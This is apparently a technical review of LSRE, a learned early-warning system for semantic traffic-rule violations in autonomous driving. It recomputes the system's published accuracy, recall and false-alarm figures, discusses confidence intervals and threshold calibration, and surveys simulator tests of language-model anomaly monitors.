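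The formula needs labels of −1 and +1, but the paper gives them as 0 and 1. With y = 0 the loss is δ whatever the score, so frames labelled 0 would not affect training. The classifier could then reach the lowest possible loss by giving every frame the same score above δ. LSRE's results rule out such a classifier, so the mistake is presumably in the text and not in the code. Nakamura and colleagues avoid the problem by using separate penalties, δ − h(z) for safe observations and δ + h(z) for unsafe ones, each cut off at zero. They also average the two groups separately, which stops the more common label from dominating.

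### Adding up the next five seconds

LSRE bases its warning on a future value, V, which adds up the scores of the predicted states:

V(t) = Σ γᵏ h(ẑ(t+k)), for steps k up to 50.

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.95, the fiftieth step counts for about 8% of what it would with γ = 1, where all steps count equally. A negative V means that, on balance, the next five seconds look unsafe.

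Because V is a sum, it can be positive despite a short violation. Suppose a car will take one second to drive past a stop arm, and the classifier scores those ten steps at −2 and the other 40 at +1. Without a discount, V is 40 − 20 = +20, which is well within the safe range even though the car is about to break the law. Discounting makes this worse if the violation comes late in the five seconds. Latent safety filters, such as Cao and Bansal's, use the minimum instead, which in this example would be −2.

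A single wrongly negative prediction is enough to make the minimum negative. If each of the 50 predicted scores had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly negative, the minimum would be negative for 39% of safe futures. The true figure would be lower because errors in neighbouring steps tend to occur together. Still, a sum averages out this kind of noise, while a minimum does not. The lowest average over any one-second stretch would be a reasonable compromise, and it would catch the violation in the example.

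LSRE's sum doesn't include a search for the safest action, unlike the value in a latent safety filter. V can therefore become negative while the driver or planner still has time to brake, which is an advantage for a warning system.

The last step applies a pair of thresholds to keep the alarm from flickering. Cheng and colleagues measured their effect on 30 minutes of ordinary CARLA driving, with car-following, lane-keeping, traffic lights and uneventful encounters with pedestrians. The thresholds cut the false-alarm rate from 8.29% to 0.98%, or from roughly 1,490 to 176 of the 18,000 frames. They report no such figure for the VLM. Nothing in that half hour broke a semantic rule, so the result is little evidence of how often false alarms occur beside a stopped school bus. The next section works out that rate from the other scores.

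### Ten clips of each variant

The dataset has 100 clips for each of the three familiar scenarios. For each variant, Cheng and colleagues used ten clips for training and another 100 for testing. They report 60,000 labelled frames in total, which equals 100 clips for each of the six scenarios, so the 30 training clips from the variants must be additional. At one VLM query per second, ten clips provide only 100 answers about a variant, spread over 1,000 frames.

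LSRE was tested on new clips of variants it had already seen in training. Compared with the familiar scenes, a variant might be at step 2, 3 or 4 of the scale in the opening section, depending on whether the layout, the look of the cue or the object has changed. Compared with the ten training clips, however, every test clip is at step 1, a new recording of a known scene type. In a simulator even that step can be small, because two recordings may reuse the same street and the same 3D model of a bus. The experiment is therefore few-shot, as Cheng and colleagues call it, and it cannot show how LSRE would handle a variant that nobody had anticipated.

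It is also unclear whether they added the ten clips to the original hundred or trained on the ten alone. The claim that LSRE generalises makes sense only if they also trained on the familiar clips. But they describe the few-shot supervision as "extremely limited", which would be odd for 110 clips. If they trained on the ten alone, 81.25% measures how well a few examples teach a new scene type, and the school buses and ambulances in the main training set could have helped only through the world model.

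### Scores on familiar scenes and variants

The frame-by-frame test compared LSRE, the VLM queried directly, and a program that labels every frame safe. The published averages appear to be plain means over the three categories. If so, removing the school-bus figures from them gives the combined result for the other two categories, which the middle rows of the table show to one decimal place.

| Scenes | System | Familiar: accuracy | Familiar: recall | Variants: accuracy | Variants: recall |
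|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Always safe | 27.60% | 0% | 59.79% | 0% |
| School buses | VLM | 97.14% | 96.71% | 81.69% | 96.24% |
| School buses | LSRE | 93.32% | 93.08% | 79.88% | 93.14% |
| Emergency vehicles and construction zones | Always safe | 43.9% | 0% | 54.3% | 0% |
| Emergency vehicles and construction zones | VLM | 92.6% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Emergency vehicles and construction zones | LSRE | 87.6% | 95.1% | 81.9% | 84.5% |
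| All three | Always safe | 38.48% | 0% | 56.15% | 0% |
| All three | VLM | 94.14% | 90.38% | 84.82% | 89.71% |
| All three | LSRE | 89.51% | 94.44% | 81.25% | 87.37% |

LSRE's accuracy varied widely across the variants behind the average. It was only 72.57% on the construction-zone variant, which implies about 91% for emergency vehicles. That gap of nearly 19 points is more than twice the average fall from familiar scenes to variants. If Cheng and colleagues had chosen a different set of three rules, the headline number could easily have been several points higher or lower.

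The VLM is the most useful comparison in the table because it trained on neither set of clips. A difference in training therefore cannot explain why its accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the variants, slightly more than LSRE's 8.3. At least part of the fall must come from the clips themselves. Either the variants were harder to judge, or their labels followed a different standard from the VLM's.

The school-bus results point to the labels as a possible cause of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 15 points for the VLM and 13 for LSRE, but recall hardly changed. Both systems still caught nearly all the unsafe frames, so the additional mistakes must be false alarms. The share of safe frames also rose, from 28% in the familiar school-bus clips to 60% in the variant ones. These shares equal the accuracy of the always-safe program, which is right only when a frame is safe.

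One possible explanation is that the VLM is prompted to judge risk, while the label records a violation (see the opening section). If the variant clips contain more frames in which the car waits properly behind the bus, the VLM would answer "risk" where the correct label is "safe", and LSRE would learn to do the same. The errors would then come from the mismatched definitions rather than a failure to recognise the bus. The published scores are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it, since the same pattern would appear if both systems raised an alarm at any school bus.

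Recall on the other two categories is more worrying. LSRE missed about 5% of unsafe frames in familiar scenes and over 15% in the variants, while the VLM missed about 13% in both familiar scenes and variants. Harder clips should have lowered the VLM's recall too, so most of this loss seems specific to LSRE. It is the experiment's best evidence of a real generalisation gap. Averaged over all three categories, LSRE's recall fell by 7.1 points and the VLM's by 0.7. Accuracy alone would not reveal this difference, because LSRE's accuracy appears to hold up slightly better than the VLM's.

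On familiar scenes, LSRE had the higher recall, 94.44% against 90.38%, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that it preserved the VLM's sensitivity. But LSRE's accuracy was 4.6 points lower, so it must also have flagged more safe frames. Some of its extra recall may just come from a general tendency to flag more frames.

Cheng and colleagues say the frame-by-frame test is mainly meant to measure how faithfully a model reproduces the VLM's judgements. But the VLM itself scored 94.14%, when it should have scored 100% if the reference labels were its own answers. Either the labels came from somewhere else or the VLM gave different answers when queried again. The table is therefore better read as a test of both systems against a separate standard than as a measure of how well LSRE copies its VLM teacher.

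### Early warnings and speed

For the event test, Cheng and colleagues marked the start of each hazard by hand. An emergency-vehicle event starts when the vehicle first becomes visible within 30 metres, a construction event when the road narrows into a bottleneck, and a school-bus event when the bus activates its stop sign. The table gives event recall and average lead time as published.

| System | Emergency vehicles | Construction zones | School buses | Overall |
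|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 100%, 0 ms | 100%, 0 ms | 100%, 0 ms | 100%, 0 ms |
| VLM | 97.0%, 51.5 ms | 100%, 248.0 ms | 100%, 454.5 ms | 99.0%, 51.7 ms |
| LSRE | 99.5%, 1,480.0 ms | 100%, 3,273.5 ms | 100%, 2,792.5 ms | 99.8%, 2,515.3 ms |

The VLM's overall lead time must be a misprint, since the mean of its three figures is 251.3 milliseconds. With that correction, LSRE's warnings still came more than two seconds earlier on average. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the world model, which lets the classifier score states the car has not yet reached.

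Event recall is almost no use for measuring generalisation here, because one flagged frame is enough for a hit and all three systems therefore score at or near 100%. The table also doesn't separate variants from familiar scenes. It includes an event recall of 99.5%, which is exactly 199 out of 200 and can't come from 100 events, so the figures probably pool the 100 familiar clips in each category with the 100 variant ones. Pooled averages would hide any extra delay in LSRE's warnings on the variants.

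The speed advantage is much clearer. Over 100 queries, LSRE took a median of 9.44 milliseconds to reach a decision after receiving a frame, and 95% of its decisions took no more than 11.91 milliseconds. The VLM's median was 2,917 milliseconds, during which a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 40 metres. New frames arrive every 100 milliseconds, so LSRE usually decides well before the next one.

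The ratio of about 300 to 1 somewhat overstates LSRE's speed advantage, because Cheng and colleagues ran LSRE on a local workstation but reached the VLM over the internet, which added network delay to the VLM's time. LSRE would be about 20 to 85 times faster than a VLM that took the 200 to 800 milliseconds they quote as typical for inference. Such a VLM would still fall behind the cameras, while LSRE would keep up. A car's computer might be slower than the workstation, but LSRE could take ten times as long and still almost keep up.

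### Missing comparisons

To find out whether training on familiar scenes helped with the variants, one would need to train the classifier in three ways: on the 100 familiar clips alone, on the ten variant clips alone, and on both together. The first would give a zero-shot test. Suppose the classifier trained on both scored 81% on a variant. If training on the familiar clips alone also gave 81%, the rule would have transferred without any examples of the variant. If training on the ten variant clips alone gave 81%, the familiar clips would have added nothing. Cheng and colleagues publish only one of the three scores, without making clear which, and it is consistent with either explanation.

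The tabletop experiments by Tabbara and colleagues show that zero-shot tests are feasible. Nakamura and colleagues trained a filter to stop a real robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. They report that it also worked with new bag colours and backgrounds, though they judged this by watching the robot and did not score it. For LSRE, the test would have to exclude the variant from the training of both the world model and the classifier. Otherwise, the latent state might already have adapted to the new scenes.

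The choice of the ten clips also matters. As in the earlier two-feature example, clips that vary the misleading cue could help far more than ten near-copies. Repeating the experiment with several different sets of ten would show how much the 81.25% depends on which clips were chosen, but the published table has only one figure for each result and no measure of spread.

LSRE also lacks a comparison with a simpler encoder, such as a general-purpose image network that looks at one frame at a time, so it is unclear how much the recurrent world model contributes to the frame scores. The choice of encoder made a large difference in the maze tests by Mootz and colleagues. The score on the construction-zone variant may be low because the latent state lost the cones or the temporary lane markings, or because the classifier puts its boundary in the wrong place even though the latent state contains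 them. Training the classifier on several hundred clips of the variant, with the encoder unchanged, would help to separate these explanations. If the score stayed near 73% despite accurate labels, the encoder would be the likely cause.

A comparison of this kind would also help interpret one of the published case studies. In that clip, the car turns right at a junction and then meets a stopped school bus in its lane. The future value starts to fall as the turn begins and crosses zero 3.727 seconds before the annotated start of the danger, which coincides with the end of the turn. A side camera may already have picked up the bus. But if right turns in the training clips often led to a bus, a classifier that had learned to react to the turn would produce much the same curve. Driving the same turn into an empty street would show which explanation is correct.

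Finally, Cheng and colleagues never left a whole rule out of the training. They could have trained on emergency vehicles and construction zones, tested on school buses, and then rotated the three. LSRE's classifier receives only the latent state, so a user cannot describe a new rule to it in words, as they can with Tabbara and colleagues' filter. It could flag a violation of an untrained rule only if the scene's latent state happened to fall among those it already classifies as unsafe.

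Most of these comparisons would need no new recordings. The existing clips are enough for the three training conditions and the rotation of rules, and a different encoder could run on the same images. Cheng and colleagues list three next steps: linking the alarm to responses such as slowing down safely, integrating it more closely with the planner, and evaluating it on large-scale real driving data. They also use the rule of obeying a traffic officer's gestures to motivate the work but did not test it, so it would be a good rule to hold out entirely.

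## What the simulator scores do and do not measure

Cheng and colleagues published LSRE's accuracy and recall for every kind of scene, but its false-alarm rate only for ordinary driving. A classifier can raise its recall just by flagging more frames, so recall means little without the false-alarm rate. Readers can calculate the missing rates from the published scores, and the results change the conclusion about how well LSRE performed on the variants.

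### False alarms near a hazard

Let s be the share of frames that are safe, which equals the accuracy of the always-safe program. For any other system, the correct answers are the unsafe frames it flags plus the safe frames it passes:

accuracy = (1 − s) × recall + s × (1 − false-alarm rate).

Solving for the false-alarm rate gives

false-alarm rate = 1 − (accuracy − (1 − s) × recall) / s.

The construction-zone variant has 100 test clips of 100 frames each, or 10,000 frames. The always-safe program scored 42.03%, so 4,203 frames were safe and 5,797 were unsafe. LSRE's recall was 76.90%, so it correctly flagged 4,458 unsafe frames. Its accuracy was 72.57%, or 7,257 correct answers, so it also correctly passed 2,799 safe frames. It wrongly flagged the other 1,404 safe frames, which is 33.4% of all safe frames.

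The same arithmetic gives the other false-alarm rates in this table, none of which Cheng and colleagues published.

| Calculated false-alarm rate | LSRE, familiar | LSRE, variants | VLM, familiar | VLM, variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicles | 25.2% | 9.1% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| Construction zones | 14.6% | 33.4% | 0.3% | 13.6% |
| School buses | 6.1% | 29.0% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
| Mean | 15.3% | 23.8% | 1.2% | 17.0% |

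In half an hour of ordinary driving with no hazards, LSRE flagged 8.29% of frames without the pair of alarm thresholds that smooths its output, and 0.98% with it. The scene-by-scene scores are also unsmoothed, so they should be compared with the 8.29%. LSRE's average false-alarm rate on the variants is nearly three times as high. This is unsurprising, because the safe frames in the scenario clips come from just before, after or beside a hazard. Smoothing would probably lower the rates on the variants too, but by less, because it removes brief alarms and not one that stays on while the car waits behind a bus.

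The new figures also weaken the evidence that LSRE has a generalisation gap that the VLM doesn't share. From familiar scenes to variants, LSRE's average recall fell by 7.1 points and the VLM's by only 0.7, but the VLM's average false-alarm rate rose by almost 16 points and LSRE's by less than 9. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe frames that raise no alarm, counts both kinds of error equally and doesn't depend on the mix of safe and unsafe frames.

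| Change in balanced accuracy, familiar to variants | LSRE | VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicles | +4.8 points | +3.5 points |
| Construction zones | −16.8 points | −14.7 points |
| School buses | −11.5 points | −13.4 points |
| Mean | −7.8 points | −8.2 points |

In each category, the scores for LSRE and the VLM moved in the same direction by nearly the same amount. On emergency vehicles, LSRE's recall fell from 98.64% to 92.06%, but it also raised far fewer false alarms, so the drop seems to come from flagging frames less readily rather than from recognising ambulances less well. The published scores therefore give no clear evidence that LSRE's performance fell more than the VLM's on the variants.

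Accuracy alone would hide some of this, because the mix of safe and unsafe frames changed. On the school-bus variant, LSRE's accuracy was 79.88%, 13 points lower than on the familiar clips. If the variant had contained as small a share of safe frames as the familiar clips, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given 87.0%, a fall of only six points.

### Early warnings and constant alarms

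LSRE's frame scores are far better than random flagging would produce, and they are the main evidence that it isn't guessing. Its event recall and lead time add very little. In the event test, LSRE caught 99.8% of events and warned 2.5 seconds ahead on average. A program that flagged every frame would do better on both measures, and one that flagged frames at random would also do well. Suppose a hazard starts halfway through a ten-second clip and a program flags 15% of frames at random, which is about LSRE's average false-alarm rate on familiar scenes. The program would almost never miss the event, and its first flag would come 4.4 seconds before the hazard on average.

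Research on anomalies in time series, such as sensor readings, has had the same problem. A common score in that field gave credit for a whole event if a system flagged any point in it, as LSRE's event recall does. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that random guessing could beat the best models on this score. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the proposed replacements and found that a single random run could not easily score well on any of them. When Lyu kept the best of several random runs, some of the replacements failed, one after only three attempts. Scores based on precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall hardly changed, with one exception. A developer who tries many settings on the test clips and publishes the best result gets a similar unearned advantage.

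Research on epilepsy offers a useful baseline. *Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction* compares the share of seizures a system predicts with the share a chance predictor would catch, which equals the share of time the system spends in warning. If the warning is on 30% of the time, chance alone would catch 30% of seizures. Catching at least eight out of ten would be impressive, because a chance predictor would do so less than 0.2% of the time. Cheng and colleagues don't publish how long LSRE's alarm was on during the event test, so readers can't make this comparison for LSRE.

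Researchers who predict crashes from dashcam video have done the most to correct lead times. *Uncertainty-based Traffic Accident Anticipation with Spatio-Temporal Relational Learning* (2020) pointed out that a system can reach very long lead times when many of its alarms are false. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses videos in which annotators marked both the first visible sign of trouble and the crash. An alarm before the first sign counts as false, because whatever triggered it probably had nothing to do with the crash. This limits the average lead time to 1.86 seconds on one dataset and 1.66 on another, whereas the older method sometimes gave more than three seconds. Zhao and colleagues also report recall and lead time only at settings where the false-alarm rate is at most 10%. On the rates calculated above, LSRE would meet that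 limit in two of its six kinds of scene.

Hicsonmez, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation*, show that the usual scores can still miss false alarms that come well before the first sign. They draw three risk curves with the same lead time and nearly the same score for telling dangerous moments from safe ones, though one of the curves is also high long before anything has gone wrong. Their remedy, the Separation Score, uses the average risk before the first sign and the average after it, each between 0 and 1:

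separation = (1 − average before + average after) / 2.

A perfect system scores 1, and a program that always or never reports danger scores 0.5. The score depends on where the annotator marks the first sign of danger, a choice that Hicsonmez and colleagues describe as often subjective.

Cheng and colleagues marked only one moment for each event. For school buses, they marked when the bus activates its stop sign, and LSRE's warning came 2.8 seconds earlier on average. The warning is useful if the classifier was responding to the bus pulling over. But if every bus in the test clips eventually activates its stop sign, a classifier that reacts to any bus would get the same lead time, and on the road it would raise an alarm at every bus it passed.

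The definition of an early warning is also inconsistent. Cheng and colleagues count a warning as correct if it comes between the start and end of the hazard, but a warning in that interval can't be early. Under that definition, LSRE's 2.5 seconds would be a delay. However, LSRE's future value turns negative before the marked start in their three example clips, which suggests that the number measures how early the warning came. The detection time in those clips is when the future value crosses zero, but the low false-alarm rate of 0.98% is for the smoothed alarm. The paper doesn't make clear which output produced the average lead times. If it was the future value, no one has published a false-alarm rate for the output that gives the early warnings.

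### Counting clips instead of frames

Consecutive frames are a tenth of a second apart and look almost identical. If LSRE misses a row of cones in one frame, it will probably miss the same cones in the next, so 100 frames from one clip provide much less information than 100 frames from different clips.

LSRE's recall of 76.90% on the construction-zone variant comes from 5,797 unsafe frames. If the frames were independent, the standard error would be √(0.769 × 0.231 / 5,797), or 0.55 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would be ±1.1 points. If LSRE detected either all or none of the unsafe frames in each clip, there would be only 100 independent results. The standard error would be 4.2 points and the interval ±8 points, from about 69% to 85%.

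The truth probably lies between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for results that come in groups, such as several exam questions about the same passage. When the groups are equal in size, it multiplies the standard error for independent results by

√(1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of results in a group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With 58 unsafe frames per clip and a correlation of 0.5, LSRE's interval would extend about 6 points either side. The correction can be large in practice. On one reading test for language models, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that grouping made the standard error three times as large.

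Cheng and colleagues publish no confidence intervals, so 8 points either side is a sensible working margin of error. It may be too small, because simulated clips often share streets and vehicle models. If the 100 clips came from five street layouts, the number of independent results could be closer to five than to 100.

The usual formula for confidence intervals also becomes unreliable with small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a system gets everything right, because the interval then has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend several alternatives, including the Wilson interval, which still has a non-zero width in such cases. For 77 successes in 100, the Wilson interval runs from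 68% to 84%.

In part of the event test, LSRE caught every construction and school-bus event, apparently 200 of each. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a rule for such results in medicine. If none of n patients has a side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence. For 200 events, that means a miss rate of up to 1.5%. If LSRE missed 1.5% of events, it would still have about a 5% chance of catching 200 in a row, because 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A car that met a stopped school bus twice a day for 180 school days would have 360 such encounters, and at a 1.5% miss rate the classifier would miss five or six. The calculation assumes that the 200 events were independent.

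Intervals also show which differences are worth explaining. On the construction-zone variant, LSRE's recall was 2.5 points higher than the VLM's. Counted by clip, the interval for this difference extends about 12 points either side, so either system could be better. Since both judged the same clips, Miller's advice would be to compare them clip by clip, which removes the variation caused by some clips being harder for both. If the two systems' results had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would narrow to about 8 points either side, still far too wide to show which system is better. LSRE's recall fell by 14.7 points, from 91.61% on familiar construction clips to 76.90% on the variants. The interval for this fall is about 10 points either side, so it is probably a real difference between the two sets of clips.

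It is also unclear whether the scores on familiar scenes include clips that LSRE trained on. Cheng and colleagues used the 100 familiar clips in each category for training, validation and testing, but don't say how they divided them. Yet they report 60,000 labelled frames, which is every frame of all 600 clips, familiar and variant. If the familiar scores include training clips, they are too high, and the drop from familiar scenes to variants is exaggerated. If the scores come from a held-out part of the 100, the intervals are even wider. For example, with 20 test clips and a recall of 90%, the usual formula gives an interval of 13 points either side.

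### Few real alarms among many

About 44% of frames in the LSRE variants are unsafe, a far larger share than on the road. Suppose one road frame in 10,000 is unsafe, and a classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. In a million frames, it would flag 90 of the 100 unsafe frames and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones, so fewer than 1% of its 10,089 flags would be correct.

For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one safe frame in 11,000. LSRE's best published rate is roughly 100 times that. This problem would not show up in LSRE's own test clips. On the construction-zone variant, LSRE flagged a third of all safe frames, but 76% of its flags were correct because most of the frames were unsafe.

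Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots can make a classifier look better than it is when the cases it must detect are rare. An ROC plot shows recall against the false-alarm rate, and a 1% false-alarm rate looks excellent on it even if unsafe cases are so rare that most alarms are false. Plotting precision, the share of alarms that are correct, against recall makes this problem visible. To use such a plot for driving, a developer would have to estimate how often each hazard occurs on the road, because precision measured on a test set depends on how many hazards the tester included.

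A passenger would care more about the number of alarms than the number of flagged frames. LSRE wrongly flagged 176 frames in half an hour. If each false alarm lasted a second, that would make 18 alarms, or one every 100 seconds. If each lasted a fifth of a second, it would make 88, or about one every 20 seconds. Zhao and colleagues consider more than one false alarm a minute unacceptable for drivers, so LSRE's rate could be above or below that limit. A car that braked by itself at each alarm would presumably need a much stricter limit.

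Frame recall can also mislead, because long events dominate it. Suppose a test contains one bus stop lasting 90 frames and nine brief encounters of five frames each. A classifier that caught every frame of the bus stop and nothing else would have a frame recall of 67% but miss nine of the ten events. Event recall has the opposite problem, because it counts an event as caught if a single frame is flagged, however long the event lasts. A compromise would be to count an event as caught only if the alarm comes on in time for the car to stop and stays on until the hazard ends.

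### Agreement with the VLM is not correctness

LSRE can still be wrong about the rule even if it copies the VLM's judgements perfectly. Suppose the VLM is right on 90% of frames and the classifier agrees with it on 90%. That agreement figure is consistent with the classifier being right on anywhere from 80% of frames, if every disagreement falls where the VLM was right, to 100%, if every disagreement falls where it was wrong.

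The VLM that supplied LSRE's training labels may not have had the same task as GPT-5-mini, the VLM that LSRE was compared with. GPT-5-mini judged each frame separately, while the labelling VLM also received its own previous answer and a record of how the car had moved since then. This extra information may help it follow a developing scene, but it may also make mistakes last longer. If it wrongly classifies a bus as parked, that answer becomes part of its next query a second later. If the reference labels were GPT-5-mini's own earlier answers, the difference in input might explain why it scored 94% and not 100% on familiar scenes.

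A simulator provides a better standard. CARLA tracks every vehicle's position and speed, and whoever scripts a scene knows when the stop arm comes out, so a few lines of code can label a frame unsafe when the arm is out and the car is driving past. Tabbara and colleagues took their tabletop labels from exact simulator distances in much the same way. Other rules are harder to write down. People may disagree about whether a driver has moved over far enough for an ambulance, so several people should label those clips independently and the tester should publish how often they agreed.

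Exact labels would also show why LSRE and the VLM flagged almost the same share of safe frames on the school-bus variant, 29% and 28%. If most of those frames show the car waiting properly behind the bus, that would confirm the mismatch in definitions suggested earlier. If most show the car driving past a bus with its arm folded, both systems failed to account for the arm's position.

### Where to set the threshold

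Moving a classifier's threshold so that more scores count as unsafe raises both its recall and its false-alarm rate. Cheng and colleagues don't give the values of LSRE's two thresholds or explain how they chose them.

A common way to set a monitor's alarm threshold uses only normal driving. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) score each normal observation by how unusual it looks compared with the others, then set the threshold so that 95% of the scores fall below it. The monitor should then have a false-alarm rate of about 5% on driving like that in the sample, but this method doesn't guarantee any level of recall.

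Sinha and colleagues mention conformal prediction as a way to attach a guarantee to such a threshold. To guarantee recall, a developer would start with unsafe clips that the classifier hasn't trained on, say 99 of them, and take the lowest margin score from each, which is the one that would set off the alarm. The developer would then sort these scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the 95th, so that any score at or below it sets off the alarm. A new unsafe clip from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the order. The classifier misses it only if it lands in one of the last five, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%.

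This method works for any classifier, but a bad one will need a threshold that produces many false alarms. With ten clips, as in LSRE's few-shot training, the highest recall the method can guarantee is 10/11, or 91%. Guaranteeing 95% takes at least 19 clips, and they must be different from the ones used in training.

The argument fails when the scenes change, because a new kind of bus is no longer equally likely to land anywhere in the order. If its colour pushes the margin score towards safe, it will land among the last few places much more than 5% of the time. The maze tests by Mootz and colleagues showed that a guarantee over all scenes can also hide a failure on a rare kind. If 95% of events are ordinary and the classifier misses 2% of those but 60% of the unusual ones, the overall miss rate is still only 4.9%.

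LSRE's emergency-vehicle scores may show a shift of this kind. From familiar scenes to variants, its false-alarm rate fell from 25% to 9% and its recall fell from 98.6% to 92.1%. If the same classifier and thresholds produced both results, they made the alarm over-sensitive in the familiar scenes and much less so in the variants. A developer could recalibrate with examples of the new scenes, but those scenes would then no longer be unseen.

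### How far a variant is from the training scenes

Cheng and colleagues say that their variants differ significantly in appearance and layout, but they don't measure the difference. A fall of eight points might be a good result if a variant is very different from the original, but a poor one if the two are nearly the same.

The monitor built by Sinha and colleagues turns each observation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and finds the stored observation with the most similar embedding. It compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A tester could use the same measure to publish the similarity between each test clip and its nearest training clip, then plot recall against it. A steep fall in recall as similarity declines would suggest that the classifier mostly recognises scenes close to those it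 has seen.

But an embedding can treat the wrong scenes as similar. In the earlier example with two features, the yellow bus with its arm out was at (1, 2). A white bus with its arm out, at (1, 0), calls for the same response, but its cosine similarity to the yellow bus is only 0.45. A yellow lorry with no arm, at (0, 2), has a similarity of 0.89 to the yellow bus, even though it calls for a different response.

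A second measure could count the differences between descriptions of the test clip and the nearest training clip. The tester would describe each clip by listing its objects and how they relate, for example "arm extended from bus" or "bus ahead of car". This would distinguish a new colour from a new arm position. The measure depends on the tester listing the right objects and relations, so it would work best alongside the embedding and the five-step scale in the opening section.

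### A better test

A better test would keep LSRE's setting and rules but change the training data, the test clips and the scoring. It would use the three training conditions and the rotation of rules described in the previous section, and every version of the classifier would be tested on the same clips so that their results can be compared clip by clip. If a classifier like LSRE succeeded on a rule excluded from training, it would probably be reacting to danger or strangeness in general. The test would be fairer for a classifier that also receives the rule in words.

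The clips should come in three groups.

| Test clips | Example for the school-bus rule | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe variants | The car drives past a white bus with its arm out | Recall by clip |
| Near misses | The car waits behind that bus, or passes it when the arm is folded | False-alarm rate by clip |
| Ordinary driving | Several hours with no hazard | False alarms per hour |

Near misses are the most important addition because they expose a classifier that reacts to a bus but ignores the arm and what the car is doing. For the other rules, near misses could include an ambulance parked with its lights off and a stack of cones left on the pavement. Paired experiments with driving planners show that near misses are especially useful when they differ from an unsafe clip in only one respect.

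The tester should choose the thresholds on familiar clips and keep them fixed for everything else. The report should include the share of time the alarm is on and a baseline that raises alarms at random for the same share of time. Lead time should start from the first visible sign of the hazard, and earlier alarms should count as false. The labels should come from the simulator wherever the rule allows.

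To narrow the interval around a recall of 77% to 5 points either side, the tester needs about 270 independent clips. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the classifier must catch 300 events without a miss. False alarms require long stretches of ordinary driving. Half an hour without one is still compatible with a rate of six an hour, and showing that the rate is below one every ten hours would take 30 hours without any. The clips require less driving, since 300 of them at ten seconds each come to 50 minutes in the simulator, but they must include enough different streets and vehicles to count as independent.

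## Simulator tests of monitors that know only normal driving

Cheng and colleagues needed clips of every hazard that LSRE was meant to recognise. An anomaly monitor needs only recordings of normal driving, which are easy to collect, because it flags whatever departs from them. In principle it can react to a hazard that nobody has thought of, but harmless novelties can trigger it as easily as dangerous ones.

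Three research teams that share several members have tested monitors of this kind in CARLA, on scenes that Elhafsi and colleagues designed. About half of the drives contain semantic anomalies like the Tesla incidents in the opening section. The car passes a billboard or poster showing a stop sign in 16 drives, and meets a truck carrying traffic lights in 18. In another 15, an aeroplane, boat, elephant, robot or train stands in the next lane. Twenty more drives contain only working stop signs and traffic lights. Every anomaly made the simulated car stop somewhere unsafe, such as the middle of a junction.

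### A language model reads a list of objects

Elhafsi and colleagues built a monitor in which an object detector describes the camera image twice a second, in phrases such as "a car on the road". These phrases go into a prompt for text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI language model. The prompt instructs the model to consider, for each object, whether it is common to see while driving, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The model then labels the whole scene normal or anomalous.

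This monitor has no recordings of normal driving. Its standard of what is normal comes from the language model's training and three worked examples in the prompt. One of these examples shows an anomaly, a pedestrian whose green balloon the car might mistake for a green light.

The researchers ran the test twice, first with the detector's descriptions and then with true ones.

| Scenes | Caught, detector | Caught, true descriptions | False alarms, detector | False alarms, true descriptions |
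|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on a billboard | 94% | 100% | 14% | 4% |
| Traffic lights on a truck | 84% | 100% | 20% | 6% |
| Strange object | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| Working stop signs only | – | – | 9% | 3% |
| Working traffic lights only | – | – | 46% | 15% |
| All | 92% | 100% | 22% | 8% |

Most of the errors therefore came from the detector. It was trained on photographs, and it sometimes labelled an ordinary stop sign in CARLA as a picture of one on a billboard. A detector might do better on a real street, so the simulator may make this monitor look worse than it is.

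The 92% detection rate has the same weakness as LSRE's event recall, because Elhafsi and colleagues counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor flagged it at any moment while it was in view. In the drives with anomalies, the monitor wrongly flagged 12% of normal observations. A monitor that flagged observations at random at that rate would catch 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds, and 92% of those that stayed for ten. The perfect score with true descriptions is stronger evidence, since the false-alarm rate in the same drives was 5%.

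Some errors came from the language model. It interpreted "house on the sidewalk" as a house blocking the way. In two other scenes, one a false alarm and one a miss, listing the same objects in a different order reversed the answer. In drives without anomalies, the model flagged only 9% of the observations in which the car's object detector had made a mistake. An older monitor that measures the detector's uncertainty flagged 80%, with a similar rate of false alarms, but it caught only 30% of the semantic anomalies, so the two methods detect different problems.

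### Measuring the distance from normal driving

Sinha and colleagues replaced the language model's verdict with a measurement. As an earlier section described, their monitor turns each observation into an embedding and compares it with a store of embeddings from normal driving. An invented example with two-number embeddings shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the store includes a crossroads with traffic lights at (4, 3) and a suburban street at (3, 4). The cosine similarity of (a, b) and (c, d) is

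(a × c + b × d) / (length of the first × length of the second),

and the monitor scores a new scene by

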